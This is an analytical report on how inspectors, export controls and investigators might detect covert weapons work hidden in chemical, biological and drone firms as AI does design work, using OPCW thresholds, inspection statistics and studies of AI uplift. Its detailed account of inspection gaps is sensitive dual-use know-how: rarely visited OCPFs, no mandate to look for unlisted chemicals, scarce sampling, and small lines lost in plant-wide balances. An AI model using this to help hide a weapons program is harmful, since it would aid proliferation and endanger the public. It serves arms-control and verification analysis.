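# Detecting covert weapons programs in commercial industry when AI does the design work

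## What a covert weapons program needs and what it leaves behind

A covert weapons program is organized weapons work that a government or small group hides from other states, inspectors or its own authorities. Much of the work can go on inside ordinary companies, because most of the equipment, materials and skills are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and weapons uses. Governments and international bodies look for such programs by inspecting plants, licensing exports, searching trade records and satellite images, and listening to insiders. They developed most of these methods when designing a weapon still took a team of specialists. AI systems now do a growing share of scientific and engineering design, at low cost and mostly where outsiders cannot see it. Can outsiders still find weapons work that looks like ordinary business?

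Control over a weapon depends on how hard it is to make and how easy the making is to notice, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993), a study for the US Congress. The two are linked because a hard step usually takes money, people, unusual goods or a large building, and each of these leaves a signature, which is an observable trace such as a purchase, an emission, a building or a data record.

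### From decision to storage

A covert program starts with a decision and a budget. The decision is almost invisible because only a handful of people need to know about it. A state can also put it off for years while it builds up nuclear capability under the legal cover of a civilian program, which *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) calls "hedging." Until the state decides to build a weapon, there is no covert program to find. The budget leaves more evidence because the money moves through banks.

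The next stage, design, was a poor place to look for evidence of a covert program long before AI. Signs of design work can include a sudden hiring of specialists, scientists who stop publishing, or an order for unusual laboratory equipment. But in 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment judged that the know-how for established chemical agents was widely published. It also judged that a first-generation nuclear weapon did not require a supercomputer, so export limits on supercomputers would matter little compared with limits on the technology for producing nuclear material.

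A covert weapons program involves outsiders when it buys its inputs. UN inspectors counted more than 200 foreign suppliers, about 80 branches of foreign banks and dozens of trans-shipment companies that Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programs used between the mid-1970s and 1990 (UNMOVIC, 2005). Some of the suppliers knew the final use. The inspectors pieced this trail together afterwards. At the time, a bank or a shipping agent would have seen only a few transactions and had little reason to ask about the rest.

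The evidence left by manufacturing varies greatly by weapon. Making nuclear material takes large plants and gives off detectable emissions, although Western intelligence agencies missed one of Iraq's uranium enrichment programs before the 1991 Gulf War. For chemical weapons, the agent is clear evidence, and so is the full set of its breakdown products. A single breakdown product is weaker evidence because some legitimate chemicals decay into the same substance. Inspectors also have to get inside and sample the right spot. Biological production is even harder to detect. The Office of Technology Assessment found no signature that clearly separates early work on an offensive agent from work on a vaccine against it, and noted that a few kilograms of agent can matter militarily.

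Its cost estimates follow the same order. The cheapest open route to one nuclear bomb a year would cost about $200 million, and a larger secret program between 10 and 50 times that. A militarily substantial chemical arsenal would cost tens of millions of dollars, and a large biological one perhaps less than $10 million. These are 1993 prices, and biotechnology has become cheaper since. A cheaper program places fewer orders, employs fewer people and uses a smaller building, so it tends to leave less evidence.

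The last stages are testing, filling or assembly, and storage, and a sponsor that stops before them leaves none of their signatures. Long-range missiles need many test flights, which other states can readily see. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that other states would probably also detect a nuclear test of one kiloton (equivalent to 1,000 tons of TNT) or more. However, a state can field a workable bomb without such a test. Allison and Herzog point out that final assembly can take place in a small laboratory. For biological weapons, the late stages may be more visible than production, because storing agent in bulk and running field trials have fewer innocent explanations.

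### What the law bans

Outsiders also need to know what counts as a violation. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines chemical weapons by their purpose. Its Article II, in the text published by the OPCW (the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out the treaty's inspections), treats any toxic chemical, and any ingredient for one, as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and the types and quantities fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine and protection against chemical attack. The treaty also has three lists, or schedules, of chemicals that inspectors watch with particular care. The schedules are a tool for verification, and the ban also covers unlisted chemicals if someone makes them for use as weapons.

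A plant's equipment therefore seldom proves that a weapons program exists. "Intent cannot be inferred directly from capability," the Office of Technology Assessment wrote of chemical plants. Some multipurpose civilian plants could switch to making chemical warfare agents within weeks or months, and there are hundreds of times as many civilian chemical plants as nuclear facilities. Nuclear inspectors have a much easier job because most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty may not run nuclear plants outside international supervision, except for military uses such as submarine propulsion. The mere discovery of a hidden nuclear plant thus points to a weapons program.

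The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also defines what it bans by purpose, and it has no inspectorate. States are still discussing how to strengthen the convention. In August 2026, their working group ended its second-to-last session with a brief procedural report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

Most conventional weapons, including drones, are legal to make. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that a UN conference in November 2026 ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty even on weapons that pick their own targets. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", which has no settled legal status, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). A hidden drone factory may breach an embargo, an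 export license or a national arms law, but there is no general ban on drones. Without a right to inspect, outsiders can hardly tell a converted civilian aircraft from an unconverted one.

### Three ways to hide

A declaration is a state's formal report to an inspecting body of its relevant sites, materials and activities. Which methods might find weapons work depends largely on whether the work falls inside or outside what the state has declared.

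- Diversion is the weapons use of material or equipment from a declared civilian site. Inspectors know the address and can compare the plant's records with what is there.
- An undeclared site is a relevant facility that the state has left out. Someone has to find the building before anyone can inspect it.
- Work on an unlisted item may take place at a known address with nothing false in the paperwork, because no list covers the chemical, component or machine. Inspectors and customs officers can look straight at it without any rule prompting them to ask. Some export laws reach unlisted goods when the exporter suspects a weapons use, but that depends on the exporter's suspicion.

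A covert program can use both declared and undeclared sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, gives an example in its glossary of inspection terms. A state takes spent fuel from a declared store, secretly processes it at a declared plant, and finishes the metal at an undeclared location. Inspectors who watch only one of these places would see at most one of the three steps.

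How hard a program is to hide also depends on who runs it. A state controls the police, customs officers and courts that would otherwise be most likely to discover the work by chance, and it writes the declaration. A small group lacks that control and must hide from its own government. But it does not need hundreds of tons of weapons, so it can buy less and work in a smaller space, and its workshop will not appear in any declaration.

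International inspectors are of limited help against such groups. The obstacles these groups face are mainly national laws, chemical security and border controls, and the OPCW offers states help with all three. But national laws are uneven. Of the 24 states in the UN conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, 14 had comprehensive laws to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention, five had partial ones and five had none, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for that conference.

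### Inspections, licenses and the odds of detection

A routine inspection is a scheduled or randomly assigned visit to a declared site. The OPCW had made 4,891 visits to industry by the end of August 2025. A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to any site, declared or not, at another state's request. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop one only by a three-quarters vote. No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. An export license is a government's permission to ship a particular item to a particular buyer, usually required because the item is on a control list. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members are exporting states, keeps one list for nuclear goods and another for dual-use goods.

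None of these methods is certain to work, so inspectors think in terms of detection probability: the chance that a check will notice a violation that is really there. Suppose a store holds N containers and a cheat has tampered with D of them. The IAEA sets the number of containers to open, n, by the formula

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up,

where β is the chance of missing the cheat that the inspectors are willing to accept. With 100 containers, five of them tampered with, and a 10 percent risk of a miss, the inspectors must open 37. If the cheat needed to touch only one container, they must open 90. Small thefts are expensive to catch. The formula also assumes that measurement is nearly perfect and that the inspectors have the full list of containers, so it does nothing for a building that nobody has declared.

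A false alarm is the opposite mistake, an alert where nothing is wrong. Inspectors often use a material balance, which compares what came into a plant with what the plant used, shipped or still holds. No scale is exact, so the balance will show a gap even if nothing was diverted. If the alarm threshold is two standard deviations of the measurement error, about one in 22 balances will trigger it when nothing was diverted. Raising the threshold to three cuts that to about one in 370, but it also lets larger real losses go undetected. False alarms matter more as the search widens, because the base rate, the share of all firms or shipments that belong to a covert program, is tiny.

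### A firm with a hidden product line

A hypothetical company makes specialty chemicals for coatings and farm products. It sells 2,000 tonnes a year and has declared its plant. A few of its managers also run a hidden line that makes two tonnes a year of a toxic chemical for a weapon.

| Stage | What the hidden line leaves behind | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and funding | A private agreement; spending in the company's accounts | Insiders, perhaps a bank or auditor |
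| Design | Computer files, perhaps requests to an AI service | The AI provider, if the model runs on its servers |
| Buying | Orders for ingredients and equipment | Suppliers; a licensing office if a listed item crosses a border |
| Manufacture | Residues, waste, odd shifts, a gap in the records | Workers; inspectors who sample the right place |
| Testing | Trials that have no place in the firm's trade | Workers, neighbors, possibly satellites |
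| Filling | Munition parts and a place to fill them | Parts suppliers, customs officers, insiders |
| Storage | Guarded stock with no customer | Insiders; inspectors with access to the store |

The traces are strongest where the firm has to deal with outsiders or does something a coatings maker would never do. Design involves neither, and if the managers use an open-weight model, meaning an AI model whose files anyone can download and run without the developer seeing the use, no one outside the firm sees the design work.

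The company's size makes the hidden output hard to detect. If its records are accurate to within one percent, they can show an unexplained gap of 20 tonnes in an honest year, ten times the hidden output. A material balance for the whole plant would therefore be close to useless. A balance for a single ingredient that the firm buys by the tonne and needs for little else would be far more sensitive, provided that such an ingredient exists and someone tracks it.

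### Three tests for any method

A detection method is more likely to keep working if it tracks a scarce input, does not need the suspect to be honest, and does not rely on design being difficult.

Nuclear inspection works well in large part because the materials it tracks are scarce. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) explains that getting weapon-usable material is the hardest step in making a bomb, and that uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are relatively rare and emit radiation. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that, in general, steps that are slow or difficult without outside help make good control points, while easy steps that use common equipment make poor ones. A few chemical ingredients are almost as good control points as nuclear material, but most fermenters, machine tools and drone motors are far worse.

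States with covert weapons programs have a poor record of declaring them honestly. In 1991 Iraq declared only laboratory research on VX, a nerve agent. By 1995 UN inspectors had found evidence that the work had gone much further, and in 1996 Iraq admitted producing 3.9 tonnes, according to the inspectors' *Examples of lessons learned in the course of the work* (2005). Syria joined the chemical weapons treaty in 2013 and gave up more than 1,300 tons of declared agents, but the OPCW (2026) says new information further supports the conclusion that the former government withheld the extent of its program. In May 2026 the organization reported that dozens of undeclared chemical weapons had been found there, according to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). A false declaration still has some use because it commits the state to an account that later evidence can contradict,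 as happened with Iraq, but that evidence has to come from a source other than the suspected state.

Allison and Herzog expect that AI may soon replace some of the skilled people whom a nuclear program once had to recruit. Methods that rely on detecting those people, or the long experiments they used to run, would then find less evidence. Methods that track materials, buildings and finished weapons would lose less, since somebody still has to make the weapon. AI design could also weaken control lists, which cover items that experts already know to be dangerous. If finding an alternative to a listed chemical or component takes only computing time, more covert work can move to unlisted items.

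## What AI makes cheaper, and what still has to be built

The best-known case of AI proposing toxic chemicals dates from 2021. A Swiss arms control conference had invited the drug developer Collaborations Pharmaceuticals to talk about how others might misuse AI drug discovery. The company's software proposes new molecules and normally penalizes those it predicts to be toxic. Fabio Urbina and his colleagues made it reward toxicity instead, and it produced about 40,000 candidates in under six hours. One was a known nerve agent, and others appeared to be even more toxic, according to *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), an account from King's College London, a co-author's university.

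*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of drug design, concludes that the experiment showed how easily someone can redirect such a tool and how many candidates it then finds. But the company made none of the 40,000 molecules, so their toxicity is only predicted. A toxicity model is trained on chemicals that people have already tested, so its predictions are likely to be worst for the molecules that least resemble them. A high score also doesn't show whether anyone could make the substance in quantity or store it.

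A covert program may want a new molecule simply to stay off the control lists. Thousands of potential relatives of known chemical agents may be about as lethal and fall outside current controls, according to the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by a working group of its scientific advisers. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) called the fear of AI inventing chemical agents unreasonable because the world already has enough of them, which is a fair point about harm but less reassuring about detection.

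AI can now plan how to make molecules as well as propose them. The OPCW working group found that planning software can lower technical barriers and save time. It also found that illicit synthesis has been limited in the past by the need for hands-on experience, ingredients, specialized equipment and supply chains. Planning software supplies some of the experience, but not the ingredients, equipment or supply chains.

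### From a design to a working product

Protein design offers better evidence than the toxicity experiment, because laboratories have made and measured the proteins. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported evidence that proteins designed with the company's general-purpose models bound to their targets, the molecules they were meant to stick to. The tests covered five targets. About 11 percent of the designs bound, UA.News reported in *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026). In August, proteins designed with Claude models from Anthropic, another AI company, had bound to 14 of 15 targets, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026). The two results are hard to compare, because OpenAI's figure is a share of designs and Anthropic's is a share of targets.

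At an 11 percent success rate, most designs fail to bind, and only laboratory tests can show which ones. But if each design has an independent 11 percent chance, testing 26 gives a just over 95 percent chance of finding at least one that binds. Older screening methods often tested thousands of candidates, so AI can shrink the experimental stage as well as the design stage, and a smaller experiment needs fewer supplies. Binding is only an early step, and a protein that binds may still be unstable, do nothing useful in a body or be impossible to produce in bulk.

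The later steps depend more on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice and find hard to write down. A cell biologist can often see that a culture is unhealthy before any instrument shows it, and an industrial chemist learns what tends to go wrong when a batch gets bigger. Tacit knowledge has slowed weapons programs because a published or stolen recipe does not contain it. An AI model might partly make up for the lack of this knowledge because, unlike a manual, it can look at a photograph of a failed experiment and answer follow-up questions.

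Written tests suggest that models can supply a good deal of knowledge about laboratory practice. The biosecurity organization SecureBio has a 322-question virology test that covers troubleshooting, including tacit and visual knowledge. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to selected organizations in June 2026, and SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that it beat every earlier model on three of four knowledge tests. It could also run protein-design software by itself. These results do not show how much of this a beginner could put into practice.

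*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had access to a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. A randomly chosen 77 of them could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. The participants had no teacher or written protocol, and had to work out a series of tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus that is also used in gene therapy.

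Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6 percent) in the internet group. This difference could easily be due to chance. Specialists had expected 27 percent and experienced forecasters 12 percent. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it could have missed a useful effect.

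There are signs that AI helped modestly. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and it succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have moderately reduced the chance of success or considerably increased it.

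The trial also raises doubts about the usual view that tacit knowledge is the main obstacle for beginners. The researchers had expected cell culture to be difficult because it depends on sterile technique and a trained eye, yet 55 percent of the internet group and 69 percent of the AI group managed it. Assembling DNA was much harder, and the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials for it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. This suggests that, at least for some tasks, beginners can learn hand skills from videos, and that wrong information may be the bigger obstacle.

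The trial has three limits as evidence about covert programs. It tested mid-2025 models, which are well behind those of late 2026. It left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, the steps most likely to alert a supplier. It also studied novices, while a covert program inside a chemical company would have trained staff. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts benefit more from AI because they can ask better questions and recognize a wrong answer. The result is therefore more reassuring about amateurs than about a state or a company.

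AI companies' own assessments are more recent and less comforting. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 sets out two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could do the work of the rare experts whom a novel weapon requires. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and said that it was somewhat uncertain. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 came to the same conclusion about that model, citing weaknesses that limit how far it can replace scarce experts.

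In November, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results. In an exercise about bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' submissions without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model kept overrating the novelty of small changes to existing work. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, agreed with the decision but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

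The CB-1 judgment and the Massachusetts trial are compatible because Anthropic judged whether newer models could help, whereas the trial counted how many beginners finished. Both suggest that AI saves a lot of time on reading and computation and much less on physical work. That gap may be narrowing, but there is no comparable trial with late-2026 models.

### Simulated tests and printed parts

AI is one of several technologies that shorten weapons development. Computer simulation reduces the number of prototypes that a developer has to build and test. Engineers test a prototype to check that it behaves as they calculated, and a simulation can often serve the same purpose if earlier measurements have shown that it is accurate. Engineers can try hundreds of variants in software and build only the best few. Allison and Herzog point out that many of the relevant software packages are free or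 commercially available, and that they help a covert program avoid tests that outsiders could observe.

How many tests a sponsor can skip depends on the data it already has. A state with decades of test records can check a simulation against them, while a newcomer has few records and so more reason to test the real thing. Simulation is also better at replacing trials in the middle of development than the final one, which is meant to catch whatever the model left out. A missile program might therefore need fewer test flights, but it would still need some. A drone maker can hide its flights much more easily, because every civilian drone company flies prototypes.

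Factory technology has changed too. A 3D printer builds an object in layers from a digital file, and a computer-controlled machine tool cuts one out of a solid block. Both let a workshop make parts it would otherwise have to order from a specialist, and those orders are among the best signs of a covert program that investigators have. Allison and Herzog expect the two technologies to also reduce the need for conspicuous industrial buildings.

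In 2019, the political scientist Tristan Volpe examined what 3D printing could do for nuclear programs. The file for a printed part contains both the shape and the machine's instructions, so it supplies some of a machinist's skill, whereas ordinary computer-controlled tools still need experienced operators. A printer can also switch between products without new molds or special tools, which makes it harder for a visitor to tell what a workshop produces. The files can also be emailed across borders without passing through customs.

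Suppose a program needs 30 kinds of specialized part. If it buys them, it places perhaps 30 orders, any of which might make a supplier or a licensing officer suspicious. If it prints them instead, it buys a printer, metal powder and the files. Aerospace and civilian nuclear companies buy the same machines and powders, so these purchases look ordinary. However, the program now depends on a few expensive things, and a government that tracked the printers and powders would have fewer sellers to watch. Volpe cites an assessment that obtaining the printer, the material and the files is the only true barrier to printing illicit goods.

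Volpe did not think that 3D printing would necessarily help states hide weapons programs. Earlier advances in automated machine tools had little visible effect on relations between nuclear rivals. Digital machines can also keep records, which a state with a peaceful program could disclose to show what it had made and help clear itself of suspicion. But a state with a covert program would presumably hide some of its printers.

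AI also designs hardware. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models designed three working electronic devices from scratch during testing. A small group building drones or guidance equipment might once have needed several engineers for such work. It would still have to buy chips, motors and batteries, but these everyday goods rarely attract attention.

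### Is making things still the bottleneck?

Some scholars think that making design easier will change little, because design was never the main obstacle. Allison and Herzog cite Alexander Montgomery, a political scientist who argues that states may struggle to absorb new technologies into their nuclear programs. Complicated equipment, missing tacit knowledge and weak institutions slowed such programs in the past, and buying better tools did not fix badly run organizations. The Massachusetts trial fits this view, since about 95 percent of participants failed to complete the core tasks even with strong AI models, a stocked laboratory and eight weeks to work.

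Allison and Herzog doubt that earlier technologies are a good guide. General-purpose AI is already part of working life, so a state does not have to train people from scratch. They compare this to Ukraine, where drone-racing hobbyists became the core of the military's drone operations. They also expect AI models to gain weapons-relevant skills without any demand for them. Hardly any company would pay for a model specialized in bomb design, but many will pay for one that is good at mathematics, coding and science, and some of those abilities carry over to bomb design.

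The OPCW working group sees automation easing the bottleneck of hands-on laboratory work. AI agents can now coordinate several stages of design and optimization over long periods with little guidance. Automated laboratories, where machines carry out experiments from digital instructions, could let a customer develop a chemical without handling the ingredients or owning the equipment. The working group warns that monitoring purchases of chemicals and equipment may then reveal only part of what the customer is doing.

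Whether production remains a bottleneck when AI does the design work depends on the weapon and on what the program's sponsor already has. The case for a lasting bottleneck is strongest for nuclear weapons, because better software can improve an enrichment plant but cannot replace the plant or the uranium.

The case is much weaker for a chemical company that turns to weapons work. It already has reactors, ingredients, waste treatment and experienced staff, so it may lack only the specialized knowledge that AI can supply. Drone makers are in a similar position because their parts are cheap and much of the difficulty lies in design and software. Biological weapons are harder to assess. A program needs only small amounts of material, so skill matters more, but the best trial of AI's effect on that skill tested beginners using old models.

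### What investigators lose and what they keep

With AI, the coatings company with a hidden line of two tonnes a year might need only two or three of its own chemists for development work that once required hiring a team. It would do no sudden recruiting that outsiders could notice, and fewer people would know enough to talk. It would also have fewer failed batches, and so less unexplained waste.

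A faster program also gives inspectors less time to detect it, but only if the stage that gets shorter leaves physical traces. Suppose that inspectors visit at random, on average once every two years. The chance of at least one visit during a period of T years is 1 − e^(−T/2). If trial batches and other physical traces are present for two years, that chance is 63 percent. If AI cuts the period to six months, it falls to 22 percent. Inspectors who visit in time still have to notice the traces. Saving a year of computer work would not change these odds, because inspectors at the plant would have seen nothing during that year anyway. But it would shorten the warning time for an intelligence agency that had learned of the decision to start the program.

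The amount of ingredients is harder to reduce. If half their weight ends up in the product, two tonnes of product take four tonnes of ingredients. A process that converts 80 percent would need 2.5 tonnes, and no design can need less than two tonnes unless part of the weight comes from air or water. The company still has to buy, store and process this material, and investigators can look for it without knowing anything about the design.

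The amount of product needed is less fixed. If AI found a substance ten times as potent, the company could make 200 kilograms instead of two tonnes, with a tenth of the ingredients. Neither amount would show up in the plant's total balance, and the smaller program might escape even an inspector who would have caught the larger one by tracking a scarce ingredient.

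## How chemical plants are declared and inspected

The coatings company with the hidden line reports to its country's national authority, not directly to the OPCW. Every member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has such an authority, a government office that collects figures from companies, sends the country's declaration to the OPCW in The Hague and escorts the inspectors who come to check it. The British authority deals with about 350 organizations a year, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). An authority can collect only the information that national law allows it to demand. In November 2025, 62 of the treaty's 193 members had only partial laws to implement it or none, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025).

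### What the company has to report

The treaty's three schedules sort chemicals by their value as weapons and by how much industry needs them. Schedule 1 contains chemicals, such as nerve agents, that states developed or used as weapons and that have little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 contains weapon chemicals and ingredients with limited commercial uses, and Schedule 3 contains those that industry makes in large quantities.

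The less commercial use a chemical has, the smaller the amount that opens a plant to inspection. UKNA, the British authority, gives the thresholds in its guide for companies, *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*. Inspectors can visit any declared Schedule 1 production facility. The annual threshold is between 10 kilograms and 10 tonnes for Schedule 2, depending on the chemical, and 200 tonnes for Schedule 3.

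None of the coatings company's declared products is on a schedule, so its plant counts as an "other chemical production facility," or OCPF. These plants make unlisted organic chemicals, which include nearly every carbon compound. The treaty covers them because their equipment could be used to make chemical weapons. A state must declare a site that makes more than 200 tonnes of these chemicals a year. The threshold drops to 30 tonnes for a chemical that contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, elements common in known chemical weapons. Inspections start at 200 tonnes in either case, so a plant that makes only 50 tonnes of a phosphorus compound must be declared but is not routinely inspected.

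The company makes 2,000 tonnes a year, far above both thresholds. Its entry in the declaration gives only a name and address, codes for product types, the approximate number of plants on the site and a range for total output. It does not describe the manufacturing processes. Two extra tonnes would almost certainly leave the total in the same range, so even a truthful figure would not reveal the hidden line.

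The figures also arrive late. States have 90 days after the end of each year to report that year's activity, so the deadline for production in January 2025 was the end of March 2026. For 2024, 21 states with something to declare missed the deadline, according to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). Kuwait submitted its declaration a year late. States must also report planned activity at Schedule 2 and 3 sites before the year begins, but not at OCPFs. A short program at an OCPF could therefore end before the figures for its first months reached The Hague.

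### How the OPCW processes declarations

About 90 states submit declarations, and nearly a third of them use non-standard formats, including printed and handwritten pages. The OPCW working group on AI found that staff must enter this data by hand. Declarations come in six languages and run from half a page to more than 2,000 pages. The same chemical may appear under several names. The working group concluded that the OPCW lacks the structured data it needs to find inconsistencies and trends.

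The working group recommended an AI system that would read the declarations and put the figures into a searchable database, with people checking the results. It proposed starting with a small, closely supervised trial. The IAEA has begun to build similar tools for nuclear reports. Its system keeps a state's text exactly as submitted, including errors, so that analysts can investigate discrepancies.

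For trade in scheduled chemicals, the OPCW can compare two accounts of each transfer, because the exporting and importing states both declare it. The comparison is of limited use because the accounts often disagree. According to the OPCW's annual report for 2024 (OPCW, 2025), the declarations for 2023 covered 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals above the reporting threshold, and the two states' figures disagreed for 567 of them, or 70 percent. Many of the mismatches probably have ordinary causes, such as a cargo that leaves in December and arrives in January.

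With so many mismatches, any single one is weak evidence of diversion. Suppose that one of the 807 transfers was a real diversion and certain to produce a mismatch. An analyst who picked a transfer at random would have a one in 807 chance of finding it. Picking only from the mismatches would improve that to one in 567. If better records cut the number of mismatches to 40, the chance would be one in 40. Cleaner data could therefore improve detection considerably without any extra inspections, although only for scheduled chemicals that cross a border.

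### The odds of a visit

At the end of 2024, states had 5,502 declarable industrial facilities, of which 5,072 were open to inspection. The OPCW made 200 industry inspections that year. It made another 200 in 2025, across 39 countries, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

| Type of site | Open to inspection, end of 2024 | Inspected in 2024 | Inspected in 2025 | Minimum notice | Time limit |
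|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 (39%) | 11 | 24 hours | None |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 (18%) | 49 | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 (3%) | 10 | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| OCPF | 4,441 | 137 (3%) | 130 | 120 hours | 24 hours |

If a site has the same chance p of a visit every year, its chance of at least one visit in n years is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

For an "other chemical production facility" (OCPF) in 2024, the annual chance of inspection, p, was 3.1 percent (137 divided by 4,441). At that rate, the chance of an inspection within ten years is 27 percent, so almost three-quarters of these plants would go a decade without one. The chance reaches 50 percent after about 22 years. A Schedule 2 site, at 18 percent a year, has an 87 percent chance of an inspection within ten years.

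At these rates, if AI cuts the time that physical traces last from two years to six months, the chance that inspectors visit an OCPF during that time falls from about 6 percent to about 1.5 percent. Routine inspections were already too rare to have much chance of catching a violation at an OCPF while it was under way.

The OPCW selects sites using software that takes into account the risk each site seems to pose, judged from its declaration, and whether and when inspectors last went there. Suppose the software rates a tenth of OCPFs as high-risk and makes each of them five times as likely to be picked as each of the others. With 137 visits a year, a high-risk plant's chance of a visit within ten years rises to 69 percent, and every other plant's falls to 20 percent, compared with a simple lottery.

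Weighting inspections by risk helps only if the risk ratings are good, and they depend heavily on what the plant has reported about itself. A coatings maker with an unremarkable declaration would probably be rated low-risk, which makes a visit less likely. Giving priority to plants that inspectors have not visited spreads visits around but weakens the deterrent for a plant that has just been inspected.

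The odds of inspection also seem to vary by country. British OCPFs received 40 inspections between 2016 and 2025, while an average of 77 British organizations a year declared such production. That is about 5 percent a year, above the 2024 world average even though the period includes the pandemic. The comparison is rough because one organization can own several sites.

The number of inspections has not recovered from the pandemic. The OPCW made 241 industry inspections a year from 2015 to 2019 but only 80 in 2021. It plans 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027. If it sustained 241 a year and "other chemical production facilities" (OCPFs) kept their 2024 share, an OCPF's chance of being inspected at least once in ten years would rise from 27 to about 32 percent. But in March 2026 the Director-General warned that insecurity, travel costs and restrictions in several countries might prevent the OPCW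 from completing even the 210 inspections planned for that year.

### Inside the gates

If the software picks the coatings plant, the company gets at least five days' notice. The national authority telephones the company as soon as it hears from The Hague. An inspection team usually has two to four members, all technically trained and accepted by the host government. Officials meet the team at the airport and check its equipment against an approved list.

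Inspectors generally have a written mandate to check three things: that the declaration is accurate, that the site has no undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals (and above all does not make any), and that nobody is diverting scheduled chemicals to a banned purpose. The treaty bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, but the last two checks cover only chemicals on the treaty's schedules. If a hidden production line makes an unlisted chemical, the inspectors have no specific instruction to look for it.

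The visit begins with a company briefing that may take up to three hours. The inspectors need it because, according to UKNA, they arrive with little or no knowledge of the site and its processes. They may then take a tour before agreeing on a plan for the day.

During the physical inspection, inspectors can ask to see control rooms, pilot plants, laboratories, warehouses, waste treatment and disused buildings, and can have locked buildings opened. They commonly ask about ventilation, safety equipment and the first-aid room. A site that takes much stronger precautions than its products require would have to explain why. This part of the visit gives inspectors their best chance of noticing the hidden line because it does not depend on the company's figures.

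The inspectors then compare the declaration with the original records, including production logs, invoices, delivery notes and stock counts. At a Schedule 2 site, they work out a material balance for the listed chemicals, using records for the previous three calendar years and the current year to date. At an OCPF, they check total output for the previous calendar year and look at records up to the day of the visit. The standard procedure there does not require them to work out a balance for each ingredient, although such a balance might expose the hidden line.

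Sampling could in principle settle the matter, but it is rare. The OPCW took samples at six of the 200 sites it inspected in 2024 and completed six sampling missions in 2025. It had sampled at 11 sites a year in 2015 and 2016, and at none in 2021 or 2022. Most sampling takes place at Schedule 2 sites, although in each of the past two years one OCPF inspection in Britain included it. Even if all six samplings in 2024 had been at OCPFs, a given plant's chance of being sampled that year would have been one in 740. The analysis tests for scheduled chemicals, so it may well miss a new, unlisted one.

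Inspectors have broad rights of access, but there are limits on how they work:

- They may ask for any area, record or member of staff they need to carry out the mandate. They may also ask for samples, which the state cannot refuse.
- They may not operate the plant's equipment. Site staff take any samples while the inspectors watch.
- They may not seek information that is irrelevant to the treaty, or take documents away without the site's consent. Officials check that the inspectors have erased their computers before they leave.

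The company can protect trade secrets through managed access, which lets it cover equipment or limit who enters a room while still showing that it complies with the treaty. UKNA advises companies to use these measures sparingly because routine use looks suspicious.

Physical inspection and record checks at an OCPF may take no more than 24 hours unless both sides agree to an extension. The inspectors then have another 24 hours to write their preliminary findings, which the national authority and the company can read and discuss. A final report usually follows within two weeks.

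### What a clean report is worth

Inspectors have three labels for problems. The mildest is a request for further information, often about a wrong address or production range. An "issue requiring further attention" is more serious and can involve an undeclared activity or a badly wrong figure. An "uncertainty" means inspectors could not confirm compliance because records were missing or they did not get enough access.

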